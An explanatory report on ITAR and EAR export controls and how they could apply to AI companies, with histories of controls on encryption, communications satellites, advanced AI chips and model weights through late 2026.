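# ITAR-style controls on AI companies: why industry resists them and why security agencies may impose them

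## What are ITAR-style controls, and who could impose them on an AI company?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or knowledge reach foreigners. They cover things that a government thinks dangerous in the wrong hands, such as missiles, night-vision sensors and the drawings for making them. A company that wants to send one abroad applies for a licence and states what it is sending, to whom and for what use. Under US law, sharing knowledge inside the country can also count as an export, so an engineer who explains a controlled design to a foreign colleague in California may have exported it.

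The United States has two main export control systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military equipment. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover nearly everything else, above all "dual-use" items with both civilian and military applications. According to the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an item that falls under neither ITAR nor another agency's exclusive authority falls under the EAR. Commercial AI products have normally fallen under the EAR.

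### How the two systems work

ITAR controls the items on the US Munitions List, which it calls "defense articles". The list has 21 categories, ranging from firearms to submarines. *Purpose and Definitions*, the opening part of the regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, extends these controls to knowledge and assistance.

"Technical data" means information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and it includes software directly related to one. The term excludes information in the public domain and general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A "defense service" is assistance to a foreign person in designing, building, testing, repairing or using a defense article, whether in the United States or abroad, and it can take place without any document changing hands. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown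 University, gives the example of an American who uses an AI system to help a foreigner develop a better weapon. That person would need the State Department's authorisation even if the AI system itself were not subject to export controls.

A "deemed export" is the release of technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. Showing someone a screen, having a conversation, or handing over the password to an encrypted file can be a release. A "foreign person" is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee. Foreign companies and governments also count.

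The EAR have their own list, the Commerce Control List, and their own deemed export rule. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the country, the recipient and the use.

| | ITAR | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Arms Export Control Act | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Agency | State Department, Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Commerce Department, BIS |
| What is on the list | Weapons, military and intelligence equipment, with related technical data and services | Dual-use goods, software and technology, and some less sensitive military items |
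| Registration | Compulsory for any US maker of a defense article, even one that never exports | No general requirement |
| Nationality | Every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, plus any current permanent residency | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency |
| Public information | Exempt if public through set channels, such as libraries, patents, open conferences or government-approved release | Exempt once published without restriction, including online |
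| Foreign products with US content | A listed part stays under ITAR inside any product, however small its share | Generally covered only above 25 percent controlled US content (10 percent for a few embargoed countries); separate rules reach some goods made with US technology |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per wilful violation; civil fines; debarment | The same criminal maximum; civil fines; loss of export privileges |

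Of the rules in the table, exporters of ordinary goods find the one on foreign products hardest to believe. Some airlines and governments fit civil aircraft with equipment that detects and deflects missiles. Until October 2026, the rules treated such an aircraft as a defense article. An American who repaired its brakes for a foreign owner was therefore performing a defense service, even though the same brakes on another aircraft would have fallen under the EAR. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) ended that treatment, partly because the old rule put US repair firms at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The protective equipment itself stayed on the list.

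ITAR is less strict with close allies. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes an exemption that lets authorised users in Australia and the United Kingdom pass on defense articles without a licence, unless the articles are on an Excluded Technology List. An AI model under ITAR could therefore reach authorised users in either country without a licence, but only if the State Department left it off that list.

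The EAR are milder on paper, but they give Commerce a very fast tool. If BIS judges that a transaction could involve a prohibited use or user, it can tell the company that the transaction needs a licence, even though the item ordinarily doesn't. Lawyers call the written form of this notice an "is-informed letter". It immediately binds the company that receives it, without public rulemaking. CSET gives the example of a foreign firm about to transfer a US-origin AI model to another firm overseas. If BIS feared that the recipient would use the model to develop a missile, it could require a licence for that transfer and would most likely then refuse to grant one.

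### One engineer, one file

Take a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who is there on a work visa and opens a file on the employer's server.

Suppose the file contains guidance software for a missile on the munitions list. When the engineer opens it, the employer releases technical data to a foreign person, which counts as an export to Canada and requires State's approval beforehand unless an exemption applies. If the engineer was born in China and became Canadian as an adult, the employer has also exported to China, because ITAR counts every citizenship a person has ever held. State's policy is to refuse such exports to China.

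If the file instead contains source code from the Commerce Control List, the rules are less strict. Under the EAR, as BIS sets them out, the release counts as an export only to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. That is Canada, wherever the engineer was born, and most items on the list need no licence for Canada, so the engineer can probably open the file that morning. If the file holds object code, a compiled program that a machine can run but a person cannot easily read, there is no deemed export. Whether an AI model's learned numbers resemble source code, object code or neither is disputed. BIS could still use an is-informed letter to impose a licence requirement that covers Canada.

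Once the engineer receives a green card, opening the file is no longer an export under either system, and the engineer's country of birth no longer matters. ITAR treats lawful permanent residents as US persons, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* state that the deemed export rule does not apply to green-card holders. Carrying an unencrypted copy to Toronto would still be an export, as it would be for a US-born citizen.

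The engineer's classification here depends on permanent residence. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns defence start-ups that an employee can live and work in the country lawfully and still be a foreign person for export purposes. The employer's trust in the engineer doesn't affect the classification under either definition. A company with many staff on visas would have to sort them by immigration status and, under ITAR, by citizenship history.

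### Who decides

The Arms Export Control Act gives the President power over arms exports, and an executive order delegates that power to the Secretary of State. The State Department decides what goes on the munitions list, but the Department of Defense must agree, which gives it something close to a veto. The test for a new kind of item is whether it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage". A buyer's intention to use an item for civilian purposes does not, by itself, take it off the list.

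The State Department can add items to the U.S. Munitions List quickly. Category XXI holds articles that don't yet have their own entry, and the director of State's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy alone decides what goes into it, according to *The United States Munitions List* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. In deciding, the department considers what the article can do and how other countries control it. State treats changes to the list as foreign affairs, exempt from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments. It must notify Congress 30 days before removing an item, but the regulations set no such wait for adding one.

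State can control items that have commercial uses, as it did in 2025 when it added large uncrewed underwater vehicles to the list. The entry covered vehicles over 3,000 pounds that could operate for more than 24 hours, or travel more than 70 nautical miles, without human interaction. Commenters objected that oceanographers and oil companies use such craft. State agreed that some did and created an exemption for certain activities, but it kept the vehicles on the list because a buyer could easily turn one into a weapon. State narrowed the entry in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, a law firm, and the new wording took effect thirteen months after the original. A few weeks before narrowing it, State had said in the aircraft rule that it generally looks at the effect or utility of an item "rather than its market prevalence or economic value". An AI company that argued from the size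 of its civilian market could therefore expect State to consider the argument, but perhaps only after the control had begun to restrict its business.

Commerce runs the EAR, but State, Defense and Energy can review the licence applications that BIS receives, and the White House can take over the drafting of a rule entirely. The agency that issues a control may therefore not be the one that wanted it. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips, which BIS (2026) announced as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's security staff.

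The Energy Department controls nuclear-weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act, separately from ITAR. A general AI model would fall under that authority only because of what it contained or helped someone do. Congress can pass laws to control a technology, remove existing controls, or widen an agency's powers. In December 2022 it gave BIS authority over Americans who support any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service", and CSET points out that this authority could apply even when the underlying AI is open source.

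The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, issues no export licences under either system. An ITAR licence is by definition issued by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls or a designee, and BIS issues licences under the EAR. The NSA's influence is indirect. It belongs to the Defense Department, so its views can reach State through the Pentagon's concurrence, and State may consult other agencies, including intelligence agencies, when it classifies a product. Defence agencies can also ask for a secrecy order on a patent application, and information under such an order automatically counts as technical data. The NSA can also brief the White House or ask a company to hold something back. A company that declined would have broken no export rule unless State or Commerce then acted.

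### What "ITAR-style" means for AI

People use "ITAR-style controls" in two ways. Literally, the phrase means putting a technology on the munitions list, with registration, State Department licences and the rest of the left-hand column above. More loosely, it means any rule that requires foreigners, whether abroad or on the company's own staff, to have US government permission to receive or use a technology. The Commerce Department can impose this second kind of rule without changing the munitions list.

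ITAR itself does not cover general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, no entry on its munitions list names one. The State Department's amendments in August and September 2026 dealt with aircraft protection, underwater vehicles, denial policy and certain intelligence-related electronics and software. KPMG's *U.S. State Department extends temporary modification of USML Category XI(b)* (2026) reports that the entry for those electronics and software was extended for two years. That entry covers items that "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. It might well cover a system built to turn intercepted radio signals into intelligence, but it does not cover a general chatbot. Companies' requests for rulings on particular products are confidential, so the published list would not show a pending case.

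ITAR already covers AI built for a listed weapon. The munitions list includes multispectral imaging systems that automatically identify military targets, and a separate category covers classified articles not listed elsewhere. Friling Law says the State Department is unlikely to treat functions such as target identification, weapons guidance and the logic for autonomous strikes as separable from the weapon. It also warns that model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, may themselves be technical data.

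Whether software is controlled often depends on whether it was "specially designed". Software that a company developed for general use, or for both listed and unlisted products, can escape the entries that use this term, but only if documents from the time of development show that purpose. A laboratory that trains a general model and later sells it to the Pentagon is therefore much less likely to fall under these entries than one that adapts the model to steer a particular missile. The adapted version may be controlled even if the original is not. The laboratory's staff could also need a licence to help a foreign customer with the missile, whichever version they used.

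Commerce has already put ITAR-style control of AI models, in the looser sense, into practice. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and set licensing terms for advanced chips and certain model weights, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). By then the government had used export controls directly against a model developer. In June 2026 officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two of its models, as reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

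## What did munitions controls do to encryption and satellite companies?

US munitions controls have covered two technologies with large civilian markets, encryption software and communications satellites. Software companies responded by selling weaker encryption to Americans as well as foreigners. Satellite makers lost orders to European rivals, partly because of the controls. The government eventually moved most commercial products in both industries from ITAR to the milder EAR, but encryption companies did not get rules they could accept until 2000, and satellite makers had to wait until 2014.

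### Controls on research

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. After the Second World War nearly all its users were governments and armies, and the munitions list covered every encryption product, whatever its purpose. The commercial stakes were small at first, with US exports of cryptographic devices totaling $1.8 million in fiscal 1979.

In the 1970s academics began to make their own discoveries in cryptography. The most important was public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, planned a symposium that included such work. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a letter warning that the talks could expose the speakers and the society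 to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind ITAR. The writer, Joseph Meyer, worked for the NSA but gave only a home address. The society held the symposium anyway, and professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

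In 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office barred him from disclosing the invention to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison, and gave no reason. Engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error but said he had personally approved the scrambler order.

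The NSA feared that foreign governments would read the new research and adopt codes the agency couldn't break, or learn how weak their existing codes were. It also worried that published methods might help a foreign power attack American codes, because some of the government's encoding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that ITAR was unconstitutional where it required private researchers to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. NSA director Bobby Inman disagreed, and no court had settled the question. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers and recommended a voluntary system, in which authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal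 and could ignore the agency's advice.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It raised security concerns about two and resolved both with the authors. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented because a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried that a breakthrough paper might be published before the agency could react. The arrangement depended on unusual conditions. According to Wallerstein, the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had the expertise to judge each one.

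### Weaker software for everyone

The government struggled to control what researchers published, but it could control what companies exported. By the 1990s that power mattered far more, because computers had begun to exchange sensitive data over networks and a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why ITAR suited this market so badly. A licence could take months, and the applicant had to name the final customer, whom a company selling through resellers often didn't know. (Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer maker, and opposed the controls.)

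In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software, agreed that products using approved methods with keys of no more than 40 bits would get quick export approval. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possibilities an eavesdropper must try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, which a personal computer of the time could try in roughly a month. The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard, which the US government required for its own sensitive but unclassified data, was about 65,000 times harder to crack.

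Companies could have sold strong encryption at home and weak encryption abroad, but many sold the weak kind everywhere. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report written at Congress's request, gives examples. Netscape sold a boxed web browser with strong encryption in North America, but far more Americans used the version it offered over the internet, which had to be weak enough to export because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption and left American users to install something stronger themselves. Although writing a second version of a program was fairly cheap, marketing and supporting two versions was expensive.

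This fit what officials told the panel they wanted, which was to delay the spread of strong encryption and to have a way to monitor and influence commercial products. Diffie and Landau argue that the government came to value the controls at least as much for their effect at home as abroad. The FBI conceded to the panel that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States.

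Companies' main complaint was that they could not predict licensing decisions. Officials could refuse an ITAR licence for classified reasons that they were not allowed to share with the applicant, and no independent body heard appeals. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had called approval a formality. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. Some work moved abroad. RSA, for example, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would develop new encryption software.

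The industry's financial losses are much harder to establish. One trade group cited $160 million in known losses for 1993. Another estimated that by 2000 the controls could put $30 billion to $60 billion a year in sales of computer systems at risk. The National Research Council panel could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer might have chosen a rival because of price, and American companies had no record of sales they were never invited to bid on. The panel was more confident that the controls had weakened the encryption available to Americans.

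Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials first denied that foreign encryption products existed and then, after studies found hundreds, dismissed them as no good. The panel also read brochures and manuals for foreign products and found serious flaws in many of them, which gave the officials some support. But it had no reason to believe that comparable American products were better on average.

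### Zimmermann, Bernstein and Junger

The disputes over whether the government could control code at all involved individual programmers and academics. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government didn't challenge it. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book helped end the investigation, though nobody has confirmed this. Officials had already ruled in 1994 that a cryptography textbook was freely exportable but that a diskette holding the same programs was a defense article.

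Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export its source code, instructions for it in English, or even his academic paper about it. Bernstein sued, and State then withdrew its claim over the paper. In 1996 a federal district court held that source code was speech and struck down the ITAR rules as a "prior restraint", a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. After control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, the same court also struck down Commerce's rules, but its order did not take effect while the government appealed.

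In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision 2–1. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no deadline once a case reached the President and barred judicial review. Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, regarded source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought Bernstein might have a claim about his own academic work but could not challenge the rules as a whole.

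The opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is often quoted, but it is not binding precedent. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug announced that a larger panel would rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place because the government first loosened its rules and then persuaded the court that the dispute was moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for students. According to *Junger v. Daley*, a case summary by the ACLU of Ohio, whose lawyers represented him, he also worried that he might have to keep foreign students out of his class. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can outweigh that protection (Martin, 2000, *Junger v. Daley*). The court did not strike down the export rules. It sent the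 case back for a lower court to consider the rules as Commerce had just amended them. Unlike the Bernstein appeal opinion, this one stands. It gives programmers a constitutional argument against controls on source code, though not a guaranteed win. Whether it extends to an AI model's weights is a separate dispute.

### How the encryption controls ended

In 1996 the National Research Council panel recommended looser controls and said that 56-bit products should be easy to export. Thirteen of its sixteen members had received security clearances, so officials could not easily dismiss the panel as uninformed. That December President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but State's licensing staff moved with it and exporters still needed licences. For 1997 and 1998 the government let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop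 "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain users' keys. It relaxed the limits on 56-bit products further in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit products.

Members of Congress had been introducing bills to limit the executive's discretion. None had enough votes to override a veto, but support grew. In 1999 a bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was heading for a full House vote when Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself.

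The rules of January 14, 2000 let companies export widely sold encryption products, almost regardless of key length, after a single review that officials were supposed to finish within thirty days. Restrictions remained on many sales to foreign governments and on products for protecting large communications networks, which were the main targets of American eavesdropping. In July, after the Europeans announced that they would loosen their own controls, the administration removed licence requirements for exports to the European Union and several other countries.

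Diffie and Landau attribute the change to several pressures. The internet had created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, let programmers abroad add strong encryption to American programs after export. The Pentagon wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, and companies would not build it in for the domestic market alone. Gore was also running for President and needed Silicon Valley's support.

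The lawsuits probably helped, because a defeat in the Supreme Court could have ended the government's control over source code. But the timing suggests that Congress was the more direct cause. By acting first, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it. Relief came about eight years after the 40-bit deal and more than two decades after Meyer's letter.

### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" market

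Controls on communications satellites moved in the opposite direction, from looser to stricter. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 left the United States short of rockets, and the Reagan administration decided to let American companies launch satellites from China. By the end of 1996, the Clinton administration had put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing commercial communications satellites.

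Two launch failures led Congress to reverse that decision. In January 1995 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Hughes, and in February 1996 another, carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral, crashed seconds after lift-off. Insurers wanted an independent review of the second accident. Engineers from both companies took part, and Loral gave the findings to the Chinese without a State Department licence.

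American officials feared the advice would help China build more reliable ballistic missiles, which have much in common with space rockets. In 1999 a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that the companies had given China information that could improve both its rockets and its missiles. Scholars at Stanford University disputed much of the committee's reasoning later that year. Loral agreed to settle for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to settle for $32 million in 2003.

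In October 1998, before the committee had finished, Congress passed a law that returned commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from March 1999. Because the change was in a statute, no President could reverse it alone.

ITAR gave European manufacturers a chance to win business by avoiding American parts. Under its rule on listed parts, a single American component could give the State Department a veto over the launch of a French satellite in China. Alcatel Space, which later became Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite to avoid such components and advertised it as "ITAR-free". China launched the first in 2005. The label proved unreliable. In 2013 the State Department reached a settlement with Aeroflex, an American supplier, over unlicensed exports of electronics, some of which had gone into these satellites. Thales Alenia gave up the product line.

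The Satellite Industry Association, the American industry's trade body, put the US share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing at about 63 percent before the 1999 transfer and a little over 40 percent in the years after it. Companies used such figures to argue that ITAR had driven customers away. The timing fits, but other events in the same period could also have contributed to the decline. The telecommunications crash after 2000 cut orders for new satellites. European manufacturers had been merging and improving their products, and a weak euro made them cheaper at first. Some of Boeing's new satellites had faulty solar panels. American companies could still win business under ITAR. Space Systems/Loral, whose parent company went bankrupt in 2003, was again one of the leading sellers by the end of the decade.

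In a 2007 Commerce Department survey, American space companies estimated that ITAR had cost them about $590 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. These estimates measure ITAR's effect more directly than market share does, but the companies wanted the rules changed, so the figures are more likely to be too high than too low. The effect is clearest in China, where American satellite makers could not compete at all because they could not get licences. Elsewhere, ITAR probably made a difficult decade worse, but we cannot tell by how much from the drop in market share.

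The government eased controls on satellites after the security agencies changed their minds. In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could move to Commerce Department control without harming national security. They were concerned that the existing controls were hurting American suppliers on which the Pentagon depended. In January 2013 Congress restored the President's authority to make the change. Most commercial satellites and their parts moved to the EAR in November 2014, but the ban on exports to China remained.

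### What carries over to AI models

Encryption is most like AI in that its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. A bank and an army could use the same program, so officials set a limit based on key length. Customers soon needed longer keys than the limit allowed. A fixed limit on an AI model's size or test scores could become outdated in the same way.

AI companies would find it harder than software makers did to escape controls by weakening their products. Netscape could weaken the encryption in its browser and still sell a useful browser. Customers pay for an AI model's general ability, so a model weak enough to escape controls would be worth much less to them.

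Once someone had downloaded an encryption program, its maker could not take it back. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but a company that keeps its weights and sells remote access can cut a customer off. Remote access is therefore easier to control in practice but harder to fit under export rules. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that these rules assume a discrete transfer of an identifiable item, whereas anyone can query a hosted model from anywhere at any time.

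Foreign rivals could match American encryption with few resources. Bernstein's source code for Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, while a leading AI model requires enormous computing power and a large specialist staff. Competitors may therefore take longer to replace a controlled AI model than controlled encryption. But satellites are also expensive and hard to build, and the first "ITAR-free" one was in orbit about six years after the American rules changed.

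Encryption mainly protects its users, so weakening it left Americans more exposed to criminals and spies. This argument did the most to discredit the encryption controls, but it applies less well to AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. Hoefer adds that a government may reasonably refuse to wait for proof of danger, because it can't recall a capability once it has spread.

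The legal form of a control also affects how long it lasts. The encryption rules were regulations, so the Clinton administration could rewrite them within four months of Gore's announcement. The satellite controls were set by statute, and satellite makers had to wait almost fourteen years for Congress to change it, then nearly two more for the new rules to take effect.

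## How have AI chips and model weights been controlled since 2022, and how did companies respond?

The Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened or loosened the limits almost every year since. Its only controls on model weights as a class were in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, fought most of the chip controls. Anthropic, which needs those chips and competes with Chinese AI companies, asked for stricter controls.

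### Chips built to fit under the limit

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. In 2022 American companies designed almost all the best ones, so US officials could slow China's AI development by restricting chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security has justified the controls by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology to the armed forces.

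BIS began in August 2022 with letters requiring Nvidia and its rival AMD to get licences to sell their best data-center chips to China. On October 7 it turned those instructions into a general rule. The rule covered chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that exceeded limits on both how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.

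The October 2022 rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, much as ITAR requires one for help with a weapon. ASML, a Dutch company that builds chip-making machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant.

A year later BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Data-center chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence, which ended sales of the A800. BIS extended the requirement to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products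 and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Factories anywhere that used US technology then needed a licence to make advanced chips for these companies.

The 2023 revision also tied the licence requirement to the location of a buyer's headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence just as its parent in Shanghai did. Later rule changes left some exporters unsure whether this still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement did not cover subsidiaries that rented time on someone else's chips, and BIS did not address that gap until November 2026.

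Nvidia responded to the 2023 limits with another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP was only about half the new limit, but it had a lot of fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. Nvidia could make a weaker product and still find buyers for it, as software companies had with 40-bit encryption, though unlike them it kept selling the full-strength version at home.

### The Diffusion Rule and model weights

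BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which applied mainly to chips. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most of the world fell in between, with a default cap for each country equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. Companies could exceed the caps if they met security conditions. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

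The rule also added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time, as entry 4E091. BIS reasoned that controlling chips would achieve little if an adversary could obtain a finished model. Whether a model's weights needed a licence depended on several tests.

The first was the amount of computation used in training. Weights fell under the entry only if the developer had used at least 10^26 operations. That was between two and three times the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta had used for the largest version of Llama 3.1, the most heavily trained open-weight model at the time.

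The rule exempted open-weight models from the licence requirement, however much computation they had used. This followed the EAR's general treatment of published information, and officials also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* describes the licence requirement as covering certain "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

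A closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations was still exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer could download the better model for free. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved, unlike the fixed 40-bit limit on encryption.

A licence exception allowed companies based in the United States or the 18 allied countries to hold controlled weights in those countries if they met security requirements. Most other exports needed a licence, which officials would refuse by default.

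Suppose an American company has a closed model called Alder, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the best open-weight model is weaker, so Alder's weights are controlled. The company can copy them to its own secure data center in Ireland under the exception. It needs a licence to send a copy to a Brazilian cloud company's machines, and will probably not get one. It can still let Brazilians use Alder over the internet, because the weights do not move.

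A second company trains Birch with the same number of operations and publishes the weights, so Birch needs no licence for any country, including China. If Birch is also more powerful than Alder, its release removes the control on Alder as well, and the Brazilian company can have its copy. The export duties of Alder's maker then end because a competitor, which might be Chinese, published its weights, even though Alder has not changed.

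This design avoided burdening American companies with controls on weights that anyone could download. It also meant that the entry gave BIS no way to restrict a dangerous model if somebody published it. The chip caps affected far more sales than the weights entry did and drew most of the industry's protests.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements took effect, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Kharon, a sanctions and export-risk research company, noted that officials called the requirements "burdensome" and issued three guidance documents aimed more narrowly at China. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*, one of them warned that supplying chips could require a licence if they would be used to train AI models for Chinese military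 intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning also covered chips in cloud companies' data centers and Americans who supported such training.

The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule.

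The replacement was slow to arrive, and for about a year and a half companies planned foreign data centers around a rule the government had rejected, without knowing what would replace it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. The department withdrew it in March without publishing it.

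### Selling to China again

While the status of the worldwide rule was unresolved, the administration reversed its policy on sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 chip needed a licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the China sales. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government.

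The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the new policy into regulation. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and check both the buyer and anyone who would use the chips remotely.

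Few sales followed. BIS granted licences in May 2026, but Nvidia said they had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Chinese government had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, so an American licence no longer guaranteed a sale.

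### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

By 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS issued an interim final rule on this practice that November. The rule took effect on November 19, before any public comment, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027. The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

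The rule controls the chip itself and does not treat renting it as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip abroad needs a licence if they know that a data center in any foreign country will use it to give "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS will judge applications case by case.

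Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of TPP, added up across data centers that work as a linked whole. That equals about 760 H200s, which at ordinary efficiency would need around ten years to perform the 10^26 operations of the old weights test. The rule therefore restricts much more than the training of the largest models, since it also covers clusters that could train smaller models or run large ones for many users. BIS exempted recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat.

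A Malaysian company with two linked data centers could rent 500 H200s in one of them to a Chinese AI developer without a US licence, because the chips total about 8 million TPP. If the customer then asked for 400 more in the second building, the total would rise above 14 million and the company would need a licence before agreeing, even if the chips had been in Malaysia for a year and nothing would cross a border. Data centers that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

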